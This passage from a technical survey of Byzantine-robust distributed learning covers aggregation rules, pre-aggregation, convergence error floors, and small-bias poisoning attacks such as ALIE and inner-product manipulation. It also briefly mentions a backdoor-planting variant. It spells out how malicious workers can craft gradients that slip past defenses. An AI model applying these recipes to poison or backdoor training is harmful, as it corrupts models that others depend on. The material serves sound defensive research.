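The proof again uses workers that send 0 or 1. A rule that tolerates b̂ Byzantine workers must return 0 when n − b̂ workers send 0 and b̂ send 1, even if those sending 1 are honest. So even with no Byzantine workers, the coefficient is at least b̂/(n − b̂), which is 0.25 when b̂ = 20 and n = 100. This bound applies to both the trimmed mean and the median. Underestimating the number of Byzantine workers can be worse. In the seven-worker example, the trimmed mean was set for one Byzantine worker and included a −10 in its average.

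Median-type rules can have a large squared error relative to the honest variance even when there are no attackers. When honest workers send +1 or −1 at random, the squared error of the median and Krum in a large group is about equal to the variance. For the skewed density from the previous section, the variance is 0.75, and the median's squared error approaches about 0.058 as the number of workers n grows. The average's expected squared error is 0.75/n, which is below 0.058 with as few as 14 workers.

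In practice, the amount of accuracy lost depends on how the data is divided among workers. Median-type rules stopped at about 75% accuracy in the imbalanced digit test, where every worker drew from the same mixture of digits. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained on an imbalanced version of the same dataset with 20 honest workers and compared workers with similar data to workers with different data.

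| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The robust rules lose at most about one percentage point when the workers have similar data, but the median loses 18 when their data differ. Larger minibatches do not fix this, because they reduce sampling noise but not the differences between the workers' full gradients.

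*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports that its rule loses only a little training accuracy when there is no attack. This is compatible with the lower limit, which is a multiple of the spread of the honest gradients and applies to the worst possible input. The loss can be small when honest gradients are close together or spread roughly symmetrically.

### Bucketing

Since the error bound is κ times the honest variance, a server can also reduce the error by making the vectors more alike before it applies a rule. Such a step is called *pre-aggregation*. Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, does it with random groups:

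1. Choose a group size s and shuffle the n vectors.
2. Split them into n/s groups, rounded up, and average each group.
3. Apply the aggregation rule to the group averages.

Averaging honest vectors in groups of s cuts the expected squared distance between the averages by a factor of s. But one Byzantine vector can control its group's average. If all b Byzantine vectors land in different groups, b of the n/s averages are bad, so the Byzantine fraction is s times as high.

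With 100 workers, b = 10 and the median as the aggregation rule, κ is 5.06 without bucketing. Groups of two leave 50 averages, up to 10 of them bad, which raises κ to 7.11. But they also halve the variance, so the error bound falls from 5.06 to about 3.56 times the original variance. Groups of four leave 25 averages, up to 10 of them bad. The variance drops to a quarter, but κ rises to 36, so the bound is 9 times the original variance, worse than without bucketing. Groups of five could leave half the averages bad, and no bound would hold. If a quarter or more of the workers are Byzantine, even groups of two are unsafe.

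The method works best when b is small, because the groups can then be large. Karimireddy and colleagues set s to δ_max/δ, rounded down, and prove an expected squared error of order δρ² for Krum and the geometric median. This corresponds to an average κ of order δ, which falls to zero as the number of Byzantine workers does. Their bound for the median has an extra factor of d, which they suspected came only from how they measured noise. *Fixing by Mixing* supports that suspicion, since its κ for the median does not contain d.

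The guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. A given shuffle does not help if the vectors within each group happen to be identical, because the group averages are then as spread out as the originals. *Fixing by Mixing* argues that over a long run some shuffles will turn out badly, and that Byzantine workers can do the most damage in those rounds.

### Nearest-neighbor mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with groups chosen by distance:

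1. For each vector gᵢ, find the n − b vectors closest to it, counting gᵢ itself.
2. Replace gᵢ with their average.
3. Apply the aggregation rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the seven-worker example, the five values nearest to each honest value, counting itself, are the five honest values, so averaging them gives 1.02. Each −10 is averaged with the other −10, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and becomes −3.48. The median of the mixed values is 1.02, exactly the honest mean. Finding the neighbors takes on the order of n²d operations, as in Krum.

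If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

κ′ = (8b/(n − b)) · (κ + 1).

This works because any two sets of n − b workers differ in at most b members, so the average of the n − b vectors nearest an honest vector is the honest average with at most b vectors swapped. The swapped-in vectors are no farther from that honest vector than the ones they replace. The bound is deterministic, so it holds in every round. For any rule whose κ is constant, κ′ is of order b/n, which matches the lower limit up to a constant factor.

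The constant matters, however, so the next table uses the formulas to give the squared error bound for the median with 100 workers, as a multiple of the original honest variance. The bucketing values assume the worst-case spread of Byzantine vectors over the groups but an average reduction in variance, and they ignore a small shift in the honest mean.

| b | Median alone | Median with bucketing | Median with mixing | Trimmed mean alone |
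|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08 | 0.36 (s = 20) | 0.41 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 4.46 | 1.78 (s = 4) | 2.30 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 3.56 (s = 2) | 5.39 | 0.84 |

With ten Byzantine workers, the bound for mixing is already worse than the bound for the median alone. Mixing can also increase the actual error. In the hard case for Multi-Krum, honest workers send −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and two Byzantine workers send 0.99. The plain median returns 0, a squared error of 0.67 times the variance. Each zero is slightly closer to the 0.99s than to the −1s, so mixing changes the zeros and the 0.99s to 0.396. The median is then 0.396, and the squared error rises to 2.64 times the variance.

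By these bounds, a server should use the trimmed mean and skip pre-aggregation, but the experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* suggest the opposite. In those experiments, 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, trained a digit classifier, and the honest workers had very different mixes of digits. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without Byzantine workers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

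| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its best worst-case result with mixing, including the trimmed mean, whose bound mixing does not improve. The paper suggests that an analysis of average inputs might explain this. The comparison puts bucketing at a disadvantage, because with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17 the groups can have at most two members. Trimming four of the resulting nine averages from each end leaves only the median, so the two bucketed rules score the same. Mixing was not best against every attack. Against the small-bias attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing.

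## From a bounded error per step to a nearly stationary point

The robustness coefficient κ limits the server's error in a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and an attacker can push in the same direction every time. The proof that training still makes progress compares the decrease in loss that the true gradient would bring in each round with the damage that the aggregation error can do.

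### The descent argument

Suppose first that honest workers compute full gradients, so there is no minibatch noise. Let R be the output of the aggregation rule in round t, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γR. The quadratic cap from smoothness gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − γ⟨∇f(xₜ), R⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖R‖².

If γ ≤ 1/L, the last term is at most (γ/2)‖R‖². Expanding the square ‖R − ∇f(xₜ)‖² shows that −γ⟨∇f(xₜ), R⟩ + (γ/2)‖R‖² equals (γ/2)‖R − ∇f(xₜ)‖² − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖². Therefore

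f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + (γ/2)‖R − ∇f(xₜ)‖².

The loss falls in any round where the error R − ∇f(xₜ) is smaller in norm than the gradient. *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2022) uses this inequality with γ = 1/L and calls it a common trick, because it reduces a convergence proof to the easier task of bounding one error.

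Adding up T rounds and dividing by γT/2, as in the attack-free proof, gives

average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ₀/(γT) + average of ‖R − ∇f(xₜ)‖².

To insert κ, we need a bound on how far apart the honest gradients are. The usual assumption has two constants, G and B:

(1/h) Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖², summed over honest i.

G accounts for disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero. For example, two workers with losses x²/2 and (x − 2)²/2 have gradients that always differ from their average by 1, so G = 1 and B = 0. B accounts for disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Two workers with losses x²/2 and 3x²/2 share a minimum at 0, where their gradients agree. Their gradients, x and 3x, each differ from the average, 2x, by half its size, so G = 0 and B = 1/2.

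Without minibatch noise, the honest average is exactly ∇f(xₜ), so the squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇f(xₜ)‖². The second part is a multiple of the quantity on the left-hand side. Moving it there gives, if κB² < 1,

average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ (2Δ₀/(γT) + κG²)/(1 − κB²).

The first term vanishes as T grows and the second stays.

### Adding minibatch noise

Minibatch noise makes the honest vectors differ more, which raises their expected variance to at most σ² + G² + B²‖∇f(xₜ)‖². It also moves their average away from ∇f(xₜ), by an expected squared distance of at most σ²/h. Combining both effects in a single error term would leave a multiple of σ²/h in the bound however small the step size, even with no Byzantine workers, although ordinary SGD has no such limit.

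Ruan and colleagues avoid this by treating them separately. Write ḡ for the average of the honest vectors and e = R − ḡ for the aggregation error. In expectation, the inner product of ∇f(xₜ) with ḡ is still ‖∇f(xₜ)‖². The inner product with e need not average out, since the attacker sees the honest gradients before choosing its vectors, so the proof assumes the worst about its direction. The result is

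E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + (γ/2 + Lγ²)·E‖e‖² + Lγ²·E‖ḡ‖².

Here E‖e‖² is at most κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇f(xₜ)‖²), and the proof bounds E‖ḡ‖² by 2‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + 2σ²/h. Summing over rounds as before gives the paper's Theorem 3.1. Besides the usual assumptions on smoothness and gradient noise, the theorem requires the (G, B) bound and a (b, κ)-robust rule with b < n/2.

Choose any constant q between 0 and 1/4. If γ ≤ q/L and κB² < (1 − 4q)/(1 + 2q), then

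average of E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ Δ₀/(C₁γT) + 2γLσ²/(C₁h) + C₂κ(σ² + G²),

where C₁ = 1/2 − 2q − κB²(1/2 + q) and C₂ = (1/2 + q)/C₁.

Corollary 3.2 sets γ = γ₀/√T with γ₀ ≤ q/L. Leaving out constants and the dependence on L, the bound becomes

(Δ₀ + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

The second term is the *Byzantine error floor*, which does not shrink with longer training. Its coefficient is close to 1 for long runs. The step size shrinks as T grows, so q can shrink too, and C₂ then approaches 1/(1 − κB²).

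Ruan and colleagues report that earlier proofs either set B = 0 or assumed noise-free gradients. The theorem applies to any rule that has a finite κ and is memoryless, meaning it uses only the current round's vectors. When honest workers send running averages of their gradients instead, the same paper proves a floor without the σ² term.

A small gradient implies a nearly minimal loss if f satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*) for some μ > 0. Some nonconvex functions satisfy it, though neural network losses need not. Under this condition, Ruan and colleagues bound the loss of the final model. Their bound has a term of order κ(σ² + G²)/(μ(1 − κB²)) that does not shrink with T, and other terms that fall like 1/T. They keep the step size constant for the first half of the run and then reduce it in proportion to 1/t.

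### Why κB² must be small

If κB² reaches 1, the error can be as large as the gradient. The rule could then return zero at every point and still satisfy the κ bound, even with G = 0 and σ = 0, so the model would never move. With a slightly larger κB², the rule could return an output that moves the model uphill.

No rule has κ below b/(n − 2b), so the condition κB² < 1 can hold only if B² < (n − 2b)/b. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, B² must be below 2.25. At κB² = 0.5, the denominator already makes the floor twice what it would be with B = 0.

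Ruan and colleagues checked this calculation on a one-parameter problem with no Byzantine workers, using an artificial rule whose error was exactly as large as κ allows. They tried κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with B², and training worked over a smaller range of B² when κ was larger. This confirms the calculation for the worst permitted rule, but a real rule may tolerate a larger B².

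Norm-based screening, the rule that Zhou and colleagues study, has a more severe form of the same problem. The server discards the vectors with the largest norms and averages the rest. Suppose six honest workers all send roughly g and four Byzantine workers send −g, slightly shortened. If the server discards the four longest vectors, it removes four honest ones. The average of the remaining two copies of g and four of −g is about −g/3, so the model moves in a direction that increases the loss. With three Byzantine workers out of nine and three vectors discarded, the output is about zero.

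If the server discards exactly a fraction δ of the vectors, Zhou and colleagues bound this rule's error by 2δ/(1 − δ) times the gradient norm, plus a constant. The descent argument requires 2δ/(1 − δ) < 1, which means δ < 1/3. They point out that earlier papers using the rule had claimed a limit of 1/2. Screening by norm has no finite κ, because it can make an error even when all honest vectors are identical.

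### Why a smaller step does not remove the floor

The gradient noise σ² appears in two terms of Theorem 3.1. The term 2γLσ²/(C₁h) comes from ordinary sampling noise in the honest workers' average, and it shrinks with more honest workers or a smaller step. The term C₂κσ² comes from the error an attacker can introduce without being distinguishable from that noise. If κ stays the same, adding honest workers or reducing the step does not shrink this second term.

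Suppose the server halves the step size γ and takes twice as many steps. A constant gradient would still move the model the same total distance. Independent noise partly cancels over the extra steps, so its total effect on the model falls by a factor of √2. An aggregation error e that always points the same way does not cancel, so its total effect is unchanged. In the one-round inequality, the gain from the gradient and the leading part of the damage from e are both proportional to γ, so they balance at the same gradient norm for any small step size. The sampling noise is multiplied by γ², so it becomes negligible next to both as γ shrinks.

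A one-parameter loss shows the limit exactly. Let f(x) = x²/2, so the gradient is x, and suppose the server's output is always x + e with a fixed error e. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ(xₜ + e).

For any γ between 0 and 2, x converges to −e, where the squared gradient is e². A smaller γ only slows convergence. κ limits how large the error may be but doesn't determine whether Byzantine workers can sustain such an error against a particular rule.

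### Seventeen workers, four of them Byzantine

With n = 17 and b = 4, κ is at least 4/(17 − 8) = 4/9. Let σ² = 1, G² = 0.25 and B = 0. Leaving out constants, the floor is

(4/9)(1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.56.

Gradient noise accounts for 0.44 of this and differences in data for 0.11. If B were 1 instead of 0, the denominator 1 − κB² would be 5/9 and the floor would rise to 1.

The next table gives the full bounds with L = Δ₀ = 1. The robust server's bound comes from Theorem 3.1 with κ = 4/9 and the step size that balances the theorem's first two terms. The bound for plain averaging is the attack-free bound with all 17 workers honest.

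| Rounds | Plain averaging, no attack | Robust rule, κ = 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.56 |

The first hundredfold increase in rounds cuts the attack-free bound by about 90% but the robust bound by only 15%, because most of the robust bound does not depend on the number of rounds. At 10,000 rounds, the terms that vanish as rounds increase contribute less than 0.02 to the robust bound. Those terms still benefit from having many workers, since their noise is divided by h = 13.

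A floor of 0.56 is also the best case for any rule. The proven values of κ for common rules are much larger.

| Rule | Proven κ for n = 17, b = 4 | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 3.85 | 4.8 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 8.35 | 10.4 |
| Krum (variant with one more neighbor) | 8.67 | 10.8 |

Whether a floor is useful depends on the gradient at the start of training. Smoothness alone implies ‖∇f(x₀)‖² ≤ 2LΔ₀, which is 2 in this example. A server that never updated the model would therefore satisfy a bound of 2, while the theorem guarantees only 4.8 with the trimmed mean. The guarantee becomes informative when κ(σ² + G²) is well below 2LΔ₀, which larger minibatches can achieve by reducing σ². If each worker uses 16 times as many examples per round, and so 16 times the computation, σ² falls by a factor of 16 and the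 best-case floor drops to 0.14. Most of that remaining floor comes from differences between the workers' data.

Part of the floor can remain even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues note that their bounds also hold without Byzantine workers if κ is replaced by the rule's error coefficient when all workers are honest. For a rule prepared for four Byzantine workers out of 17, this coefficient is at least 4/13, which gives a floor of 0.38. They also trained a small network on MNIST using 17 honest workers with similar data and minibatches of one example. The network performed much worse under memoryless robust rules than under averaging. This result is consistent with a floor caused by noise, but it does not test the constants.

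### The angle condition of Blanchard and colleagues

The first convergence theorem for Krum has no floor. Blanchard and colleagues required the rule's expected output to satisfy, for some angle α below 90 degrees,

⟨E R, ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖∇f(x)‖².

This holds whenever E R lies within sin α · ‖∇f(x)‖ of the true gradient, which also keeps the angle between the two at most α. They also required bounds on the second, third and fourth moments of ‖R‖ in terms of those of an honest gradient. For step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, they proved that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1.

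The variance requirement noted earlier explains how this is possible. In full, it is

η(n, b)·σ ≤ sin α · ‖∇f(x)‖,

where σ is the noise at x and

η(n, b)² = 2(n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1))/(n − 2b − 2)).

With 17 workers and b = 4, η is about 9.7. If σ = 1, the gradient norm must exceed 9.7, so its square must exceed 93. To be useful, training has to bring the squared norm far below that. The requirement can hold all the way to a stationary point only if the noise also disappears there, which can happen when one model fits every training example perfectly.

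The theorem also requires the loss to be three times continuously differentiable, and far from the origin its gradient must stay above a fixed size and point roughly outward. Roberts and Smyth describe the gradient condition as the loss being "convex enough" outside a bounded region. They note that it excludes networks with soft-max activation functions, because these have flat asymptotes.

Their simplified theory replaces these conditions on f with ordinary L-smoothness and a lower bound on the loss. It needs only the second moment of ‖R‖, and it lets the gradient noise grow with the loss and the gradient. But it guarantees convergence only in expectation, which is weaker than convergence with probability 1. For step sizes proportional to t^(−p), with p between 1/2 and 1, the smallest expected gradient norm over T rounds is of order T^(−(1−p)/2). As p approaches 1/2, this approaches T^(−1/4),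 the standard rate for SGD on nonconvex losses.

This theory has no floor either, because it keeps the angle condition as an assumption about the rule. Suppose Byzantine workers can shift the expected output by a distance s directly against the gradient. The inner product is then ‖∇f(x)‖² − s‖∇f(x)‖, and the angle condition fails once ‖∇f(x)‖ drops below s/sin α. In the 17-worker example, s can be as large as 0.75 under the κ bound. Roberts and Smyth acknowledge that proofs of the angle condition for Krum and the geometric median need something like the old variance requirement. The difficulty has therefore moved from proving convergence to proving that a rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A κ bound can be proved for a rule without any condition on the size of the gradient, and the resulting theorem states the remaining error explicitly.

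### Yin and colleagues' bound for the population loss

Yin and colleagues had already proved a nonconvex guarantee with an explicit error floor for the setting where each worker computes full gradients over its N stored examples. Their guarantee is for the population loss F, the expected loss on a new example, so the remaining error comes from having limited data.

Let V² bound the variance of a single example's gradient and S the skewness of each of its coordinates. For the coordinate-wise median, their Theorem 3 defines an error level r of order

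V(δ/√N + √(d·log(nN)/(nN)) + S/N),

leaving out constants and some factors inside the logarithm. With γ = 1/L, where L is now the smoothness of F, at least one of the models reached within 2LΔ₀/r² rounds has ‖∇F‖ ≤ √2·r, with high probability. The descent argument explains these numbers. If the server's error is at most r in every round, the average squared gradient is at most 2LΔ₀/T + r², which equals 2r² at that number of rounds.

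The workers reuse the same examples, which complicates the proof because the current model then depends on the data used to compute the next gradient. Yin and colleagues handle this dependence by bounding the error simultaneously at all parameter values in a bounded region large enough to contain the whole run.

The number of parameters d then becomes a serious restriction, because the theorem requires √(d·log(nN)/(n(1 − δ))) to be less than 1/2 (again leaving factors out of the logarithm). There must therefore be more than 4d honest workers, which means more than four million for a model with a million parameters. The trimmed mean avoids this condition, but its error bound has a factor of d and its proof assumes thinner tails in the gradient distribution. In both cases the bias falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples per worker.

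The theorem of Ruan and colleagues removes the link between d and the number of workers, and extends the guarantee to other rules, minibatches and workers with different data. It does not replace the result for the population loss when workers reuse a fixed dataset. Yin and colleagues' bound also shrinks faster as δ falls. A local gradient over N examples has variance V²/N, so a κ of order δ would give a squared error of order δV²/N, while their squared bias is of order δ²V²/N. With 1% Byzantine workers, their squared bias is a hundred times smaller than that error, ignoring constants. Their bound assumes that each coordinate of the honest gradients has limited skewness or thin tails, whereas the κ bound has to hold for any set of honest vectors.

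## Attacks that hide a small bias in the gradient noise

The convergence bounds cover the worst case, in which the aggregation error points in a harmful direction in every round. In a *small-bias attack*, Byzantine workers try to produce such an error by sending vectors that lie within the spread of the honest ones. Each round then looks normal, but the errors accumulate over many rounds and damage training.

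### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg described the best-known small-bias attack in 2019 in *A Little Is Enough*, and later papers call it ALIE. In every round, the Byzantine workers

1. estimate the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ of the honest values in each coordinate j,
2. choose a number z, the same for all coordinates,
3. all send the same vector, whose coordinate j is mⱼ − zsⱼ.

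In the original version, the workers send trained model parameters instead of gradients, but the calculation is the same. If all workers draw from the same data distribution, the attackers don't need to see the honest vectors, because they can estimate the mean and spread from correct gradients computed on their own data. This makes the attack more practical than one that needs the full access allowed by the standard fault model. However, a NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* pointed out that the paper doesn't specify whether the malicious workers in its experiments were limited to their own data.

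The formula for z comes from the median. To control the median, the Byzantine workers need some honest values to lie even farther out than their own. The number they need is

r = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b,

which brings their side up to a majority. For normally distributed noise, the largest suitable z satisfies

Φ(z) = (h − r)/h,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The 2019 preprint divides by all n workers instead of the h honest ones. In its example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, so r = 2, Φ(z) = 48/50 and z = 1.75. But only 26 workers are honest, and on average about one of their values would lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations. For an average of two to lie beyond z standard deviations, the attackers need Φ(z) = 24/26, which gives z = 1.43. The conference reviewer restates the condition with honest workers only, as do two later attack papers, *Byzantines can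 also Learn from History* (2022) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024).

### Twenty-five workers, five of them Byzantine

With n = 25 and b = 5, the attackers need r = 8 of the 20 honest values to lie beyond their own. This gives Φ(z) = 12/20, so z = 0.253.

Suppose 20 honest and five Byzantine workers train a model with one parameter, and the server takes the median of their gradients. The honest gradients are normally distributed with standard deviation σ around a true gradient of 0.1σ. This is positive, so the parameter should decrease. All five Byzantine workers send 0.1σ − 0.253σ = −0.153σ. If eight honest values lie below this, as they do on average, the Byzantine values are ninth to thirteenth in the sorted list. The median is the thirteenth value, −0.153σ, so the server increases the parameter and the loss rises.

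The number of honest values below −0.153σ varies from round to round. It is at least eight in about 58% of rounds, and in the others the median is somewhat higher. Over many rounds the median averages about −0.07σ, so the model still drifts uphill. If the gradient grows as the model drifts, as it does on a quadratic loss, the drift stops where the true gradient reaches about 0.17σ and cancels the bias. The squared gradient there is 0.03σ², about a tenth of σ²/3, the smallest error floor that the convergence theorem gives for any rule with five Byzantine workers out of 25.

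The shift can point in any direction, even along the gradient, as long as the direction stays the same. If the true gradient is −0.1σ, the same shift speeds up the descent at first and then carries the parameter past the minimum to the same balance point. *A Little Is Enough* adds z standard deviations to the mean, while *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on a federated learning defense, subtracts them.

The next table gives the average bias in each coordinate for the same 25 workers, assuming normally distributed noise. The Krum row also assumes a model with many parameters and independent noise in each.

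| Rule | Byzantine values 0.253σ from the mean | Byzantine values extremely far from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.05σ | unlimited |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.08σ | 0.40σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.17σ | 0.31σ |
| Krum | 0.25σ | none |

Extreme values bias the median and the trimmed mean more than values hidden in the gradient noise do. Lowering one input can never raise the output of either rule, so an attacker who wants a low output should send the lowest values possible. Hiding is necessary only against a rule that compares distances, such as Krum, or a server that inspects the vectors for outliers. Hiding also lets the attacker use the same vectors against several rules without knowing which one the server uses.

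### Why Krum and Bulyan accept the same vectors

ALIE exploits the same weakness of Krum as the single-coordinate attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, but spreads the error over all d coordinates. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with standard deviation s, the squared distance between an ALIE vector and an honest vector is about (1 + z²)ds², while the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2ds². When z is below 1, an honest vector is therefore closer to the ALIE vector than to other honest vectors.

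The Byzantine vectors are also identical, so the distances between them are zero. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by the sum of its 18 smallest squared distances to the others. For an ALIE vector with z = 0.253, four of these are zero and the other 14 are about 1.06ds², for a score of 14.9ds². An honest vector scores about 31ds², so Krum selects a Byzantine vector.

Bulyan's coordinate-wise check excludes values far from their coordinate's median, but ALIE produces no such values. Bulyan's selection step can increase the attackers' share of the vectors by keeping theirs and discarding honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* notes that with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this share can rise from 24% of all vectors to 48% of the selected ones.

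### The original tests of ALIE

The experiments in *A Little Is Enough* used 51 workers and two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5, Krum lost the most accuracy, followed by Bulyan and then by a variant of the trimmed mean that averages the values closest to the median. Plain averaging lost the least. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, where 20% of the workers were Byzantine and z was 1. The CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The last column is calculated from the relative losses reported in the paper.

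| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean variant | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. In the MNIST test, 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by 0.36 standard deviations. Krum doesn't dilute the vector it selects, so it lost 33% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the workers corrupt. But averaging is easy to defeat in other ways, and the paper suggests that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one worker send a huge vector to defeat plain averaging and use ALIE with the rest.

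These tests used larger shifts than the formula for z allows. For 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, counting only honest workers gives z = 0.36. The distance calculation above implies that Krum should reject shifts beyond about 1.36 standard deviations in this setup, but it selected the malicious vectors at 1.5. Perhaps this is because real gradient noise is less regular than independent normal noise.

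Later papers also set z by hand. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* sets it to 1. *FedSECA* reports that the value computed from the number of workers was ineffective in its setting, and instead chooses z by its effect on undefended training. The formula is therefore better understood as a condition for controlling the median than as a way to find the most damaging shift.

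CIFAR-10 was much more sensitive than MNIST. When all 51 workers shifted their values by half a standard deviation and the server averaged them, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST but from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. *A Little Is Enough* attributes the difference to greater variation between workers on a harder task, which gives an attacker more room. The abstract of the published version states that the attack works if the variance between workers' gradients is high enough.

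The paper also reports a variant that plants a backdoor. The model then misclassifies inputs chosen by the attacker, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by up to about eight on CIFAR-10.

The claim in *A Little Is Enough* that its attack, ALIE, defeats all existing defenses was too broad. A reviewer noted that the paper overlooked DRACO, which has several workers compute the same gradients and makes no assumption about how Byzantine workers behave. The same reviewer thought that experiments on three models and small datasets, with a single arrangement of workers, were not enough to validate an attack.

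### Inner-product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, approached the problem through the direction of the update. For a small step to lower the loss, the inner product ⟨∇f(x), R⟩ of the true gradient with the server's output R has to be positive. Their attack tries to make it negative. Every Byzantine worker sends

−ε · ḡ,

where ḡ is the average of the honest gradients and ε is a positive number. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* puts this attack and ALIE in one form. Both send the honest average plus a multiple of a fixed kind of vector, which is minus the standard deviation in ALIE and minus the average itself in inner-product manipulation.

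The best ε depends on the aggregation rule. A large ε works against the median because moving an outlying value farther out does not change the median. Xie and colleagues analyze the case b = h − 1, where honest workers outnumber Byzantine workers by one. If all Byzantine values in a coordinate lie below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. They show that its expected value is negative whenever the true gradient in that coordinate is positive but below s/√(h − 1), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. For 13 honest workers, this threshold is 0.29s. The threshold is conservative for normal noise, since the smallest of 13 values then lies on average 1.67s below the mean.

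Krum rejects distant vectors, so the attacker needs a small ε. The vector −εḡ is then close to zero, which is well within the spread of honest gradients when the noise is large compared with the gradient. In one of the paper's examples, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1. Krum picks the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to its four nearest neighbors. For each −0.1, these neighbors are the other two copies of −0.1 and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which gives a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

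The paper's theorem for Krum uses the same effect. With b = h − 3, all but two of a Byzantine vector's scored neighbors are identical copies of it, whereas an honest vector has a positive distance to every neighbor. The theorem assumes more than 52 honest workers for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1, and it assumes that honest gradients lie within ‖ḡ‖ of their average. These conditions are only sufficient, and Krum failed with far fewer workers in the experiments.

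In those experiments, Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 12 were Byzantine in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests. The median failed at both positive values of ε, 0.1 and 10. Training stalled at ε = 0, where the Byzantine workers sent only zeros. This is expected because the median of 25 values that include 12 zeros is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10. Xie and colleagues did not use MNIST or test Bulyan, and say only that Bulyan may share Krum's flaws.

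Earlier experiments missed the problem because they tested other kinds of attack. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum easily rejects. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers with altered labels, whose gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones.

From these results, Xie and colleagues conclude that bounding the distance between the server's output and the honest average is not enough, and they propose a new definition of robustness that requires a nonnegative expected inner product. They do not dispute the earlier theorems, whose error floor already allows for uphill steps once the gradient is small. The new definition is also insufficient, because a rule that always returns zero satisfies it without training anything.

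### Why no memoryless rule can remove the bias

Karimireddy and colleagues ruled out a broad class of methods, which they call permutation-invariant, as a defense against both attacks. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the gradients of each round are reshuffled among the workers, even with a different shuffle in every round. All memoryless rules belong to this class. So does centered clipping that starts from the previous output, because it uses the past without tracking which worker sent which gradient.

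For any such method, there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ,

where μ measures how strongly the loss curves upward. The proof compares two situations with one parameter x.

1. All workers are honest, and the loss is μx²/2 − Gx, which has its minimum at G/μ. A worker's gradient is usually μx, but with a small probability p it is the outlier μx − σ/√p. With G = σ√p, these gradients are correct on average and their variance is at most σ².
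2. The loss is μx²/2, which has its minimum at 0, and every honest worker sends exactly μx. In each round, the Byzantine workers reproduce the number of outliers that would have occurred in the first situation, by having that many of their own workers send μx − σ/√p.

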